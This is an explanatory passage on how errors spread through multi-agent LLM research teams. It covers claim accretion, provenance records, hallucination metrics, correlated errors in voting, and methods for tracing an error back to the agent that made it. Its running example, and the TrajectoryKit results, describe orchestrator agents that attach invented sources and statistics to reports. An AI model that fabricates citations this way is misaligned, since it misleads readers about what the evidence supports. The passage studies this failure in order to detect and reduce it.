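Some of those alterations may have been improvements. An agent told to write a verified summary of a claim it can't verify might reasonably reply that there is no evidence for the claim, and the program could class that reply as a contradiction. Cao and Dou acknowledge that a message can contradict an unsupported claim without being false.

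### Provenance records

In a second set of runs, Cao and Dou attached a provenance record to each claim. The record contained the claim's source, evidence, support status and history. Each agent had to return the claim and the record as JSON, a format with a labelled field for each piece of information.

With records, accretion almost disappeared. In the one-model chains it never exceeded 0.021. In the mixed chain it was zero for the first three stages, 0.027 after Mistral and 0.029 at the end, compared with 0.590 without records. At the last stage, 95.7% of the mixed chain's messages kept the original claim, up from 31.3%.

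Mistral was again the weakest model, returning a complete record only 64.6% of the time. Granite, the next model, did so 99.9% of the time. The test checks each agent only against the record it received at that stage, so Granite could score this high without restoring what Mistral had left out.

It isn't clear which part of the change helped. The records marked the claim as unsupported, but they also put it in its own field, where a model could copy it. The perfect scores in the first three stages suggest that much of the agents' work was copying. Copying is a sensible way to pass on a single claim, but an agent that has to merge ten notes into a paragraph can't just copy them.

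The format of messages can by itself affect how many facts survive. In *Faithful, Not Corrective*, Zeng (2026) passed sets of twelve facts through six agents. With a very small model, recall fell by 21.8 percentage points between the first agent and the sixth when messages were in free prose, but by only 4.7 when they were in JSON with fixed fields. After the first agent, however, only 80% of the facts were recoverable from JSON, compared with 96% from prose written under an instruction to preserve every fact and number. Cao and Dou could have separated the effect of format from that of provenance by running a chain that passed the claim in JSON without a provenance record.

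A format that reliably preserves facts also preserves mistakes. In a test with the same small model, Zeng replaced a person's name with a wrong one after the third agent. Depending on the format, the wrong name survived past the sixth agent in 83% to 100% of chains. In matching chains without the replacement, the correct name survived in 86% to 100%. Nothing else in the messages revealed the right name, so the agents had no way to correct the error. The error didn't noticeably damage the other eleven facts.

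In the FEVER experiment, people had already labelled the claims, but in a working research team an agent or a judge would have to fill in the support status in the record, and could get it wrong. *From Agent Traces to Trust*, a 2026 survey of provenance in agent systems, separates sources that an agent merely cites from those that have been checked and found to support the claim. Without that distinction, a record could make the orchestrator's invented source 2 look more credible.

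*PCM* (2026) proposes that a program outside the agent record each tool call in a log that nobody can alter undetected. When the agent sends a message, the relevant log entries go with it. An agent that falsely claimed to have opened source 2 would have no entry to attach, but the log would not show whether source 1 supports "12% a year".

### A study in which the score fell

In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) report the opposite trend. They ran 500 chains, half with two agents and half with three, on ten topics including photosynthesis, the Roman Empire and black holes. Each agent after the first received the original question and every earlier answer before writing its own.

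The "hallucination score" runs from 0 to 1 and is meant to measure, with help from a judge, how far an answer's claims depart from a list of reference facts. In the three-agent chains, the score fell from 0.422 for the first agent to 0.272 for the last, while factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769. In the two-agent chains, the score fell from 0.413 to 0.345 and accuracy from 0.795 to 0.790.

Revision isn't the only cause of the fall, because the model also changed from agent to agent. GPT-5.3's average score equals the average for all first agents to six decimal places, and Llama 3 70B's equals the average for all third agents. The main experiment therefore appears to have always put GPT-5.3 first, DeepSeek-V3 second and Llama third.

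Jamshidi and colleagues also tried all six orders of the models. Chains ending with Llama had final scores of 0.263 and 0.271, and those ending with GPT-5.3 had final scores of 0.326 and 0.338. GPT-5.3 averaged 0.418 as the first agent, so its score was 0.08 to 0.09 lower when it came last and could revise other models' answers. If the two sets of runs are comparable, revision helps, but it explains only a little more than half of the headline fall of 0.150.

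Some of the improvement came from deleting claims. The researchers matched claims between consecutive answers and classed 35.2% as corrected, 19.4% as weakened and 11.4% as deleted. Another 3.8% were "overcorrected", meaning that a correct claim became distorted or unsupported, or disappeared unnecessarily.

An agent can lower the score by deleting claims, without adding any true ones. Suppose an answer has six true claims, each scoring 0, and four false ones, each scoring 1. Its average is 0.40. If the next agent deletes two false claims and one true one, the average falls to 2/7, or about 0.29. The reader is better off without the two false claims but has also lost a true one.

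A single model with retrieved documents was more accurate than the chain of three agents, at 0.815, but had a higher hallucination score, at 0.352. Another table in the paper gives 0.798 and 0.333 for what appears to be the same method, which doesn't change either comparison.

### How the hallucination score works

Jamshidi and colleagues define the score in two ways. The simpler definition uses only similarity, and works in four steps.

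1. Convert the claim and each reference fact into an embedding, a list of numbers representing a text. Then calculate the cosine similarity between the claim and each fact, which is 1 if their embeddings point in the same direction.
2. If the closest fact falls below a set threshold, give the claim a score of 1.
3. Otherwise, turn the similarities into shares that add up to 1. The share for a fact with similarity *s* is e^*s* divided by the sum of e^*s* over all the facts.
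4. Compare these shares with an ideal in which the closest fact has a share of 1 and the others have 0. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the two, a measure of difference that runs from 0 to ln 2, or about 0.69, with natural logarithms.

Suppose there are ten reference facts. The claim matches one perfectly, with a similarity of 1, and has a similarity of 0.3 to each of the other nine. The share of the matching fact is

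*p* = e¹ / (e¹ + 9e^0.3) = 2.718 / 14.867 ≈ 0.183

The divergence compares both sets of shares with their midpoint. For the matching fact, the midpoint is *m* = (1 + 0.183) / 2 ≈ 0.591. This gives

score = ½ [*p* ln(*p*/*m*) + (1 − *p*) ln 2] + ½ ln(1/*m*) ≈ ½ (0.352) + ½ (0.525) ≈ 0.44

So a perfect claim scores 0.44 on a scale where 0 should mean no hallucination. The same claim would score 0.53 with twenty reference facts instead of ten. With ten, it would still score 0.24 even if the other nine facts had the lowest possible similarity, −1.

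A false claim can get nearly the same score. "Counted trips fell 12%" differs from "Counted trips rose 12%" by one word. If their embedding similarity is 0.9, the false claim scores 0.45, and if it is 1, the false claim scores 0.44.

Such high similarities are common. *Focus On Facts* (Adeola, 2026) compared each of 8,327 texts with a near-copy in which one fact or logical relation had changed, and with a faithful rewrite. The embedding model gave the altered copies an average similarity to the original of 0.99, and the rewrites 0.83. The altered copy scored higher than the rewrite in 99.6% of cases. The rewrites were about five times as long as the originals, which made the test unusually hard.

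The problem also appears in short sentences, though less consistently. *Enhancing Negation Awareness in Universal Text Embeddings* (Cao, 2025) gives an example in which eight of nine models rated "Polar bear DNA may help fight obesity" as closer to its negation than to a good paraphrase. Across the most closely matched pairs in Cao's dataset, however, the paraphrase was closer in 77% of cases.

The headline figures in *Hallucination Cascade* appear to use the other definition, which combines a rule-based score with a judge's estimate. The paper lists the hallucination score as a hybrid measure, and its comparison of versions of the method gives 0.272 for the full one. The 0.44 in the example therefore can't be compared directly with the fall from 0.422 to 0.272.

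The rule-based part is 1 minus the similarity to the closest fact, adjusted by a penalty for resembling known patterns of error. The judge can recognise a contradiction that similarity misses, but the way the two parts are combined works against it:

score = *w* × rule-based score + (1 − *w*) × judge's score

The weight *w* increases with the average similarity of the claims to the reference facts, minus a deduction if the similarities vary a lot. It exceeds one half whenever the average minus this deduction is positive. The judge therefore counts for less in the cases where it is most needed, when a false claim is worded like a true one.

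Suppose an answer contains one false claim that has a similarity of 0.95 to a reference fact. Its rule-based score is 0.05 if we ignore the penalty for error patterns. If the judge gives the claim a 0.95 probability of being false and the setting that controls the weight is 1, then *w* is about 0.72 and the combined score is 0.30, below the study's average of 0.361 for all answers. A true claim with the same similarity, which the judge gives a 0.05 probability of being false, would get a combined score of 0.05. The combined score therefore separates the two claims much less clearly than the judge's score does.

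Sinha (2025), in *The Semantic Illusion*, tested how well similarity scores and a language-model judge detect ChatGPT answers that are unfaithful to the documents supplied. A similarity threshold that caught about 95% of the unfaithful answers also flagged every faithful one. A GPT-4o-mini judge caught only 67% of the unfaithful answers but wrongly flagged just 7% of the faithful ones. A small entailment model did no better than similarity. This is a concern for Cao and Dou, because their classes depend on such a model, though their task is probably easier because they mostly compare short texts with a single claim.

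### Why one study finds growth and the other decline

The two studies' methods would often score the same change in opposite directions. Suppose a note repeats a misprint, "Counted trips rose 12%", and the next agent corrects it to 1.2%. Cao and Dou's method would probably class the correction as a contradiction and count it as unsupported, unless the supplied evidence contained the right figure. Jamshidi and colleagues' score should fall, because the claim now agrees with the reference facts.

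| | Cao and Dou | Jamshidi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Starting text | A claim with no evidence for or against it | An answer about a well-known topic |
| What a later agent sees | The previous message | The question and all earlier answers |
| Models | Five small open models | GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B |
| Standard of comparison | The original claim and any evidence | Reference facts and a judge |
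| A false claim passed on unchanged | Success | A hallucination |
| A false claim deleted | Usually a lost claim | Usually a lower score |

The agents also had different opportunities to correct errors. A large model that knows about photosynthesis can correct a mistake from memory, while a small model given an obscure, unverifiable claim can only repeat it, change it or refuse.

Shared evidence can also weaken a distortion as it passes down a chain. In *Upstream Influence, Downstream Re-Anchoring in LLM Agent Chains* (2026), three agents judged the same official evidence in turn, and each passed its view to the next. When only the first agent also saw comments that pushed it towards one view, its judgement shifted by 0.171, the second agent's by 0.105 and the third's by 0.078, so less than half of the distortion remained after two hand-overs.

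The instructions also affect how much information survives. Zeng told agents to pass on the complete message, and a stronger model, DeepSeek-v4-flash, preserved at least 97% of the facts through six agents in every format. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, instead told Gemini 3.0 Flash to share "the important parts" of a news article. After 100 hand-overs, an average of 8.8 of the article's 26 marked details remained, with most of the loss in the first 20 hand-overs. Names and places tended to survive, while hedges, quotes and attributions tended to disappear. People rated text that had passed through the chains as more credible but remembered fewer facts from it.

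These two results come from different models and chain lengths, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of the instruction. *The PIMMUR Principles* (2025) tested it more directly by repeating an earlier telephone-game experiment without its instruction to be "as accurate as possible", and concluded that the instruction had produced the earlier experiment's high fidelity. An orchestrator that asks its agents for "key findings" may therefore lead them to leave out qualifiers it needs.

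Stronger models don't remove the problem when agents have to work something out for themselves. In *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, Liu (2026) had chains of eight agents learn the hidden rules of small text games. Each agent played once and left a note of up to 300 characters for the next. When a note misstated a rule, GPT-6 Astra corrected the error in the next note 20% of the time and repeated it 49% of the time, compared with 16% and 60% for GPT-6.1-Sol.

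Liu then let each agent read the full record of earlier games before writing its note, but didn't allow longer notes. In the ten games where each model had fallen furthest behind a single agent that remembered everything, this closed 82% of the gap for GPT-6 Astra and 70% for GPT-6.1-Sol. Asking GPT-6.1-Sol to revise the old note or to list what was confirmed, ruled out and still open made little difference. The games are much simpler than research, so the size of the gain may not carry over. But a team can do the same by having the orchestrator reopen source 1 before it writes about cycling, instead of relying on the researcher's note.

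## Whether agreement between agents is evidence of truth

Suppose the orchestrator gives the same question to three researchers, and all three answer that counted trips rose 12%. Most people would trust that figure more than one researcher's. The Marquis de Condorcet set out the reasoning for votes in 1785. Applied to agents, it goes like this:

1. Each agent is right more often than wrong.
2. The agents err independently, so a mistake by one doesn't make a mistake by another more likely.
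3. Agents that err independently are rarely wrong at the same time.

Therefore, when the agents agree, their answer is probably true.

### What independence is worth

Suppose the question has a yes-or-no answer and each of the three agents is right with probability *p*. The majority is right if all three are right, which has probability *p*³, or if exactly two are, which has probability 3*p*²(1 − *p*). Adding these gives:

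majority right = 3*p*² − 2*p*³

If three agents are each right 80% of the time and err independently, a majority vote is right 89.6% of the time. If they always err together, voting leaves accuracy at 80%.

Real agents fall in between. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026), a study of trading signals from three language models, represents this by giving each question its own chance of a correct answer, so the agents tend to do badly on the same questions. The table applies that model to three agents that are each right 80% of the time. A correlation of 0 means they err independently, and 1 means they always err together.

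| Correlation of errors | Majority right | All three agree | Right when all three agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 89.6% | 52.0% | 98.5% |
| 0.2 | 85.1% | 61.6% | 94.5% |
| 0.4 | 82.5% | 71.2% | 90.4% |
| 0.8 | 80.2% | 90.4% | 83.1% |
| 1 | 80.0% | 100% | 80.0% |

At a correlation of 0.4, voting loses about three quarters of its benefit. The agents also agree more often than independent agents would, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right. A developer should therefore be suspicious of a team that rarely disagrees. Sasahara, Naito and Fujie (2026), in *A latent dimension of Condorcet's jury theorem for multiple AI advisers*, call the missing disagreement a "dissent deficit", but note that easy questions can also cause one.

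Voting also helps only if the agents are right more often than chance. If three independent agents are each right on 40% of a set of obscure yes-or-no questions, their majority vote is right on 35.2%.

### How often models make the same mistakes

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* that when two models on one leaderboard both got a multiple-choice question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Two models picking at random among three wrong options would agree a third of the time. Errors were slightly more similar between models from the same company. They were also more similar between more accurate models, even from different companies, so replacing a team's models with more accurate ones may make their errors less independent.

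In *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, Li and Hai (2026) collected 174,384 approve-or-reject votes from 28 models on tasks such as deciding whether evidence supports a claim. They treat each vote as the result of a hidden score and estimate the correlation between different models' scores. This "latent" correlation is higher than the ordinary correlation between errors. For agents that are right 80% of the time, a latent correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an ordinary one of about 0.37.

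Other studies use different measures. *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?* (Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues, 2026) reports error consistency, which is 0 when errors coincide as often as the models' accuracies predict and 1 when the models err on the same claims. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compares errors in forecasts, and *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) compares how far models' responses to 62 tasks departed from what they should have been.

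| Study | Models compared | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Li and Hai | One model asked repeatedly | Latent correlation | 1.00 (median) |
| Li and Hai | Open models from different families | Latent correlation | About 0.6 |
| Li and Hai | Leading models from different makers, on false claims | Latent correlation | 0.90 (only three pairs) |
| Pavlíček and colleagues | Two sizes of Qwen | Error consistency | 0.52 |
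| Pavlíček and colleagues | Qwen and Gemma, from different makers | Error consistency | 0.78 |
| *The Oracle's Fingerprint* | GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini | Correlation | 0.74 to 0.82 |
| *Response drift across frontier large language models* | Claude and Gemini | Correlation | 0.12 |

Asking the same model again adds the least evidence. A model from a second maker may still make the same errors, and Li and Hai found no clear difference between pairs from the same family and other pairs after adjusting for ability. The last row is an exception, but *The Oracle's Fingerprint* found a correlation of 0.74 for models from the same two makers on another task, so independence on one task evidently doesn't carry over to another.

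With a latent correlation of 0.6, a majority of three agents that are each right 80% of the time would be right about 83% of the time. Adding more agents helps only up to a point. Li and Hai give the error rate of an unlimited majority as

Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √ρ)

where ρ is the latent correlation and Φ(*x*) is the chance that a standard normal variable falls below *x*. With *p* = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, this is Φ(−1.09), or about 14%. Independent agents would bring it to zero.

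Unanimous agreement is also less reliable than it would be if models erred independently. In Kohli (2026), *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, nine models from seven families were right on 90.9% of the items on which they all agreed, whereas independence would predict 99.99%. People had disagreed about many of those items, so some of the answers counted as errors are debatable.

An official who sees three agents agree usually can't tell whether the question was a hard one. So although errors may often coincide only because some questions are hard for everyone, that doesn't make the agreement stronger evidence of truth for the official.

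Agents can also share a source. If the city's page has a misprint, three researchers who read it carefully will all report 12%, even if their own mistakes are independent.

### Whether debate improves accuracy

In *Improving factuality and reasoning in language models through multiagent debate* (2023), Yilun Du and colleagues tested whether discussion could correct mistakes. Several copies of one model answered a question, read each other's answers and revised their own. The final answers were more accurate than a single answer, on both factual questions and arithmetic. But a debate uses several times as much computing power as one answer, so a fair test has to give a simpler method the same amount.

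Pavlíček and colleagues review later, fairer tests of debate. Most of debate's advantage came from taking a majority vote over the agents' first answers, and longer debates often lowered accuracy. In one recent comparison with an equal limit on reasoning tokens, a single agent did at least as well as five multi-agent designs, unless the text it had to read was badly corrupted. In another, debate scored 1.3 points higher than repeated voting, a difference within the margin of error.

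Pavlíček and colleagues then ran their own comparison, using 300 claims that professional fact-checkers had already examined. They gave every method the same passages, some relevant and some written for other claims. In their "Tribunal" team, two agents quote passages for or against the claim, and a program checks that the quotations exist. An auditor then judges what each quotation shows without knowing which side it was meant to help. The program derives a verdict from the remaining quotations, or abstains.

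| Method, all using the same small model | Correct, out of 300 | Tokens per claim |
|---|---|---|
| One answer | 186 | 3,754 |
| Majority of five answers | 196 | 18,678 |
| Tribunal | 164 | 17,244 |
| One answer, replaced when the Tribunal reaches a verdict | 195 | About 21,000 |

The Tribunal scored lower than the single agent mostly because it abstained on 132 claims, 63 of which the single agent got right. When the Tribunal did decide, it was right 78% of the time, against 75% for the single agent. Using it to overrule the single agent worked about as well as voting, but replaced seven correct answers with wrong ones.

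The agents could also agree on a verdict that the evidence didn't support. In a second test, Pavlíček and colleagues removed the relevant evidence and left only passages written for other claims. One claim was that being vegan for a year saves 365 animals, and one of the passages mentioned a prank website called React 365. Both proposing agents quoted that passage as refuting the claim, the auditor agreed, and the Tribunal returned "refuted". All three agents ran on the same small model. With a larger model as auditor, the Tribunal abstained.

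Using an auditor from another maker didn't make the errors more independent. Among the claims that the larger Qwen model got wrong alone, the Tribunal's verdicts were wrong in 24 of 52 cases with a Qwen auditor and 32 of 59 with a Gemma auditor. The difference is small enough to be chance, but it doesn't support simply mixing models from different makers.

### Reviewer agents and an invented artist

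An arrangement that takes less compute has one agent write and another review. Kwartler, Berman and Aqrawi (2024), in *Good Parenting is all you need*, asked seven models to write a blog post about "the Danish artist Flipfloppidy", who doesn't exist. A second agent reviewed the post for invented content, and the writer could then revise it. They ran each of the 49 pairings of writer and reviewer 100 times.

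Llama 3 70B identified the fabrication in 98% of cases and corrected its own post in 86%. The figures for the weaker Mixtral 8x7B were 55% and 46%. Gemma 7B identified no fabrications in several pairings. These models are now old, and the experiment is mainly of historical interest.

Catching this fiction is also much easier than catching a wrong date. Everything in the post is false, so a reviewer can correctly reject all of it just because the name is unfamiliar. If a post about a real Danish painter gave the wrong year for one exhibition, everything else would look right, and the reviewer would have to know the year or look it up. Kwartler and colleagues also describe no comparison with real artists, and without one, a reviewer that called every artist invented would get a perfect score.

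### A model of false consensus

Jamshidi (2026), in *Collective Hallucination in Multi-Agent LLMs*, treats a false claim somewhat like an infection. Agents answer a question in rounds, and each reads the previous answers of the agents connected to it. The chance that one agent adopts another's claim is

σ(β₁ × confidence − β₂ × disagreement + β₃ × influence)

where σ turns any number into a probability between 0 and 1, and the βs set the weight of each term. Confidence is how sure the agent that made the claim is of it, disagreement is the difference in meaning between the two agents' answers, and influence depends on their places in the network. Nothing in the formula depends on whether the claim is true. A confident false claim spreads as easily as a confident true one. As agents repeat it their answers grow more alike, which makes further adoption more likely.

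Jamshidi uses three main measures:

- The hallucination rate is the share of claims that are both unsupported and incorrect.
- The amplification factor is the rate in the last round divided by the rate in the first.
- The reproduction number estimates how many further adoptions a false claim causes. Below 1, the claim should die out.

In this defence, an external verifier checks each claim. The defence then reduces an agent's weight in the final vote to 1/(1 + λ*H*), where *H* is the agent's hallucination rate and λ sets the severity of the penalty. If λ is 10, an agent with a rate of 10% counts half as much as one with no false claims. The defence also disconnects any agent whose rate exceeds a set limit, and a limit of 20% worked best.

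Jamshidi tested six agents, built on three models, with 1,317 factual questions over five rounds. When Jamshidi injected false claims, the defence cut the hallucination rate from 11.8% to 7.2% and raised accuracy from 81.2% to 86.7%. Without injected claims, the undefended team had a hallucination rate of 1.8% and an amplification factor of 0.94, meaning false claims became slightly rarer as the agents talked. (Another table in the paper gives 0.6% and no change.) The experiment is therefore evidence about resisting injected claims, but it doesn't show that discussion leads ordinary teams to false beliefs.

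When there were planted claims, the amplification factor varied with the layout of the team. Without a defence, it was 1.18 when the agents formed a ring, 1.37 when every agent read every other agent, and 1.45 when a few well-connected agents passed on most of the messages.

Most of the defence's benefit came from checking claims against something outside the conversation. The verifier alone brought the hallucination rate down to 8.9%, nearly two thirds of the full defence's improvement. When Jamshidi made 30% of the verifier's decisions unreliable, the rate rose to 11.9%, no better than with no defence. The defended team's hallucination rate still grew by 8% between the first round and the last (an amplification factor of 1.08), even though its reproduction number was 0.81, and a value below 1 should mean that false claims die out.

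### Lying sources and facts that nobody mentions

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes a test of whether an agent notices a liar. The agent made decisions, such as which route to take, using partly overlapping reports from four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. Nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. At higher rates of lying, Claude Mythos 5's accuracy stayed near 85%, while the Sonnet models' accuracy fell to about 62%. The agent could spot the liar only because the honest scouts had independently seen some of the same things.

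A team can also reach a false conclusion without any lies. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a choice between two options. The facts all four knew favoured the wrong option, and only one agent knew each decisive fact. After discussion, groups of Mythos 5 agents chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of other models chose correctly 17% to 36% of the time, although a single agent with all the facts was right almost every time. In the cycling team, all three researchers might agree that trips are growing while the only one who had read about the previous year's decline never mentions it.

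### When agreement can count as evidence

The simplest safeguard is to collect every agent's answer before any agent sees another's. This stops agents from copying each other, but not from making the same mistakes. It is also the best-tested design, since ordinary voting works this way. In Pavlíček and colleagues' experiment, five separate answers from one model scored 3.3 points higher than one answer (95% interval 0.3 to 6.7). Such tests use questions with a short list of possible answers, so it is less clear how much the method would help with a long report.

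When researchers also retrieve separately, each writing its own queries and opening its own pages, a misprint on one page can't explain why they all agree. None of these experiments compares separate with shared retrieval on real web pages. Pavlíček and colleagues deliberately gave every method the same passages, and Anthropic's scouts had separate views but were scripted. Separate searches can also lead back to one origin, for example when three news sites repeat the same press release. An orchestrator should therefore count original sources, which the trace can help identify, rather than agents that agree.

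There is little evidence that choosing agents that make different mistakes helps, though the approach looks promising. Pavlíček and colleagues got their largest improvement, 10 points, from a Tribunal in which a small auditor that readily gave verdicts could overrule a larger model that often held back from giving one. The combination was right on 186 claims, the same number the small model got right alone with a single answer.

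A developer can also measure how reliable a team's agreement is by giving it questions with known answers and counting how often it is unanimously wrong. Li and Hai tested a version of this on four tasks. They used half the items to estimate each model's errors and the correlations between them, then predicted the loss from the groups' mistakes on the other half. The predictions explained 96.7% of the variation in that loss, against 84.0% for predictions that assumed the models' errors were independent. Both halves came from the same tasks, though, so a team measured on general fact-checking would need to be tested again on cycling statistics before anyone relied on its agreement about them.

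## Finding which agent introduced an error

A developer who finds an unsupported sentence in a report needs to know which agent to fix. Hirsch and colleagues find the responsible agent by working backwards from that sentence, checking each agent's output against the text it received.

### Testing one agent against its own inputs

The test assumes that everything an agent received is true and correctly cited. The agent must write only what its inputs support and keep their citations. For each sentence, a judge (GPT-5 mini) works through five steps and stops at the first failure.

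1. Copy out every passage in the inputs that supports any part of the sentence. A program confirms that the passages appear there word for word, and the judge checks whether together they establish the whole sentence. If they don't, the verdict is "hallucination", which here means unsupported by the agent's inputs.
2. Find the citations that belong to each passage.
3. Set aside the passages without citations and repeat the entailment test. If the rest don't establish the sentence, the verdict is "uncited input reliance".
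4. Find the sentence's own citations. If it has none, the verdict is "uncited output".
5. Keep only the passages whose citations all appear in the sentence, and test again. If these don't establish the sentence, the verdict is "insufficient citations".

A sentence that passes every step is correct. These invented examples show an orchestrator failing in each of the four ways.

| The researcher's note | The orchestrator's sentence | Verdict |
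|---|---|---|
| "Counted trips rose 12% in 2024 [1]." | "Counted trips are rising 12% a year [1]." | Hallucination |
| "Counted trips rose 12% in 2024." | "Counted trips rose 12% in 2024 [1]." | Uncited input reliance |
| "Counted trips rose 12% in 2024 [1]." | "Counted trips rose 12% in 2024." | Uncited output |
| "Counted trips rose 12% [1]. Bus trips fell 3% [3]." | "Counted trips rose 12% and bus trips fell 3% [1]." | Insufficient citations |

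If the note cites two pages for the same fact and the orchestrator keeps only one, the last step drops the passage and fails the sentence, even if the remaining page is enough to support it. Some of the mistakes the test counts are therefore harmless to the reader. The test also has no verdict for surplus citations, so an orchestrator that copied the researcher's note exactly but added the nonexistent source 2 would pass.

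For snippets copied directly from a page, the judge only checks whether the full page supports the snippet. This catches extracts that have lost important context.

### Following a sentence back through the trace

Hirsch and colleagues look for errors that reach the reader by starting with citation recall, the share of claims needing a citation that are supported by their cited sources. When a sentence in the final report fails this check, they run the local test on the agent that wrote it. If that agent fails, they attribute the error to it and stop. If it passes, they test the agents that wrote the supporting passages, and continue backward until they find an error or reach a raw page.

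In the cycling example, the search is short:

1. The report says "cycling is growing 12% a year [1][2]". A program removes source 2 because its address isn't in the trace. Source 1 doesn't support a yearly rate, so the sentence fails.
2. The orchestrator's input was the note "cycling rose 12% in 2024 [1]", which doesn't establish a yearly rate either. The verdict is hallucination, and the orchestrator takes the blame.
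3. The search stops. Nobody tests the researcher, who dropped the word "counted".

If the orchestrator had copied the note exactly, it would pass the local test. The sentence would still fail if the judge detected that source 1 covers only counted trips. The search would then move to the researcher, whose note goes beyond what the page supports. But the judge might miss such a small change, because its instructions treat a statement as fully supported if "most information" in it has support.

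The method therefore blames the last agent that made a detectable error, who may not have been the first to make one.

### Results for AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit

Hirsch and colleagues ran the three systems on 20 questions from Du and colleagues' benchmark and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. Citation recall was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. The table shows how often each agent made a mistake and its share of the errors in the final reports.

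| System | Agent | Model | Sentences with a mistake | Share of final errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI-Q | Orchestrator | GPT-5.2 | 30.9% | 84.7% |
| AI-Q | Planner | GPT-5.2 | 22.0% | 0% |
| AI-Q | Researcher | Nemotron Nano 30B | 70.8% | 14.8% |
| AI-Q | Searcher (summaries) | Tavily, a search service | 62.0% | 0.4% |
| MS-Agent | Orchestrator | GPT-5 | 16.8% | 52.6% |
| MS-Agent | Reporter | GPT-5 mini | 61.6% | 47.4% |
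| MS-Agent | Researcher | GPT-5 mini | 46.6% | 0% |
| MS-Agent | Searcher (summaries) | GPT-5 nano | 0.9% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Orchestrator | gpt-oss-20b | 92.5% | 100% |
| TrajectoryKit | Researcher | gpt-oss-20b | 50.0% | 0% |
| TrajectoryKit | Searcher (summaries) | gpt-oss-20b | 14.9% | 0% |

Agents that condensed one page at a time made the fewest mistakes. Few snippets contained mistakes either (3.8% of AI-Q's and 6.4% of MS-Agent's). AI-Q's search summaries, which merge up to three pages, were wrong far more often.

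Hallucinations made up about 31% of the final errors in AI-Q, 11% in MS-Agent and 95% in TrajectoryKit, whose orchestrator often attached an invented statistic to a real source. MS-Agent's reports sometimes cited its agents' notes by internal codes that mean nothing to readers. Each note lists its web addresses, so a program could probably repair many of those citations without changing the agents.

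### Why AI-Q's orchestrator causes most of its final errors

AI-Q's researcher makes mistakes more than twice as often as its orchestrator, yet 200 of the 236 final errors are attributed to the orchestrator and 35 to the researcher. This is partly because the orchestrator writes the report, so all its mistakes reach the reader, while the researcher's do so only if the orchestrator uses them.

The order of the search also understates the researcher's errors, because if both agents distorted a claim, as in the cycling example, the search attributes the error only to the orchestrator. A perfect orchestrator would therefore remove fewer than 84.7% of the errors, since some of those sentences probably rest on faulty notes that the search never checked.

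The report contains fewer of the researcher's mistakes than one might expect. The orchestrator handled 69.1% of the report's sentences correctly. If those sentences had drawn on the researcher's notes at random, about 49% of all sentences (0.691 × 0.708) would have contained a researcher's mistake. Assuming one error per failed sentence, the trace attributes an error to the researcher in only about 6% of all sentences (14.8% of the 41.3% that fail).

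The orchestrator may choose the better-supported claims, or take facts from the raw snippets that AI-Q attaches to the researcher's notes. Some of the researcher's mistakes may also be harmless, for example if the full page supports something that the researcher's extract left out. The study doesn't distinguish between these explanations.

The same arithmetic gives a rough check on the orchestrators' figures. It implies that AI-Q's orchestrator spoiled about 35% of the sentences in its reports, close to the 30.9% that the local test found. For TrajectoryKit the figures are 92.9% and 92.5%, but for MS-Agent they are 37.6% and 16.8%. The internal note codes may cause this gap, since the method accepts them in messages between agents but discards them in the final report. Until somebody explains the gap, MS-Agent's nearly even split between orchestrator and reporter is hard to interpret.

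### Whether weaker models explain the errors

In AI-Q and MS-Agent, the orchestrator uses a stronger model than the researcher, and hallucinations make up a smaller share of the orchestrator's mistakes. In AI-Q, they account for 79% of the researcher's mistakes but 31% of the orchestrator's. In MS-Agent, they account for 92% of the researcher's mistakes, 78% of the reporter's and none of the orchestrator's. TrajectoryKit uses the same small model in every role, and most of each agent's mistakes are hallucinations. Hirsch and colleagues suggest that model strength explains the pattern, but acknowledge that they didn't test this with a controlled experiment.

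The results also show that the mistake rate depends on the task. TrajectoryKit used the same model in every role, but its mistake rate rose from 14.9% for summarising one page to 92.5% for writing the report. GPT-5 nano, the smallest model in MS-Agent, also summarised one page at a time and had the lowest mistake rate in the study, 0.9%.

Hirsch and colleagues attribute the difference between that 0.9% and TrajectoryKit's 14.9% to the models, and describe the summaries as otherwise identical. But MS-Agent's summariser reads at most 50,000 characters of a page, compared with 200,000 in TrajectoryKit, and MS-Agent forwards very short pages unchanged. Both differences probably make summarising easier in MS-Agent.

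A fair test would change one model and keep everything else the same, for example by giving AI-Q's researcher GPT-5.2. If the researcher's mistake rate stayed near 70%, the weak model would not be the main cause.

### How well the method agrees with people

Hirsch and colleagues had graduate students label 50 sentences from AI-Q. Two annotators independently chose one of six labels for each sentence: the four errors, "correct" or "needs no citation". A third settled any disagreements. Before that, the annotators' agreement was κ = 0.71, where

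κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The method matched the final labels for 76% of sentences, with κ = 0.62, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement. The 76% and the κ together imply that chance alone would have produced about 37% agreement. With only 50 sentences, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% runs from about 63% to 86%.

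The trace also depends on finding the right supporting passages, because they determine which agent it tests next. The method's choice of input sentences matched the annotators' in 75% of relevant cases. Hirsch and colleagues argue that these two checks validate the whole trace, because following it involves no further judgement by a model.

Mistakes can still accumulate from step to step. To attribute an error to the researcher correctly, the method has to rule out the orchestrator, follow the right passage and assess the researcher's note. If these steps succeed independently 76%, 75% and 76% of the time, all three succeed in about 43% of cases. That estimate is probably too low, because a method that confuses two kinds of citation error can still identify the right agent. But wrongly flagging the orchestrator ends the search immediately, which would inflate the share of errors attributed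 to it.

The annotators also labelled only sentences from AI-Q. The results for MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit therefore depend on a method that people have not checked on those systems, whose logs and citations need different handling.

### Whether the two fixes worked

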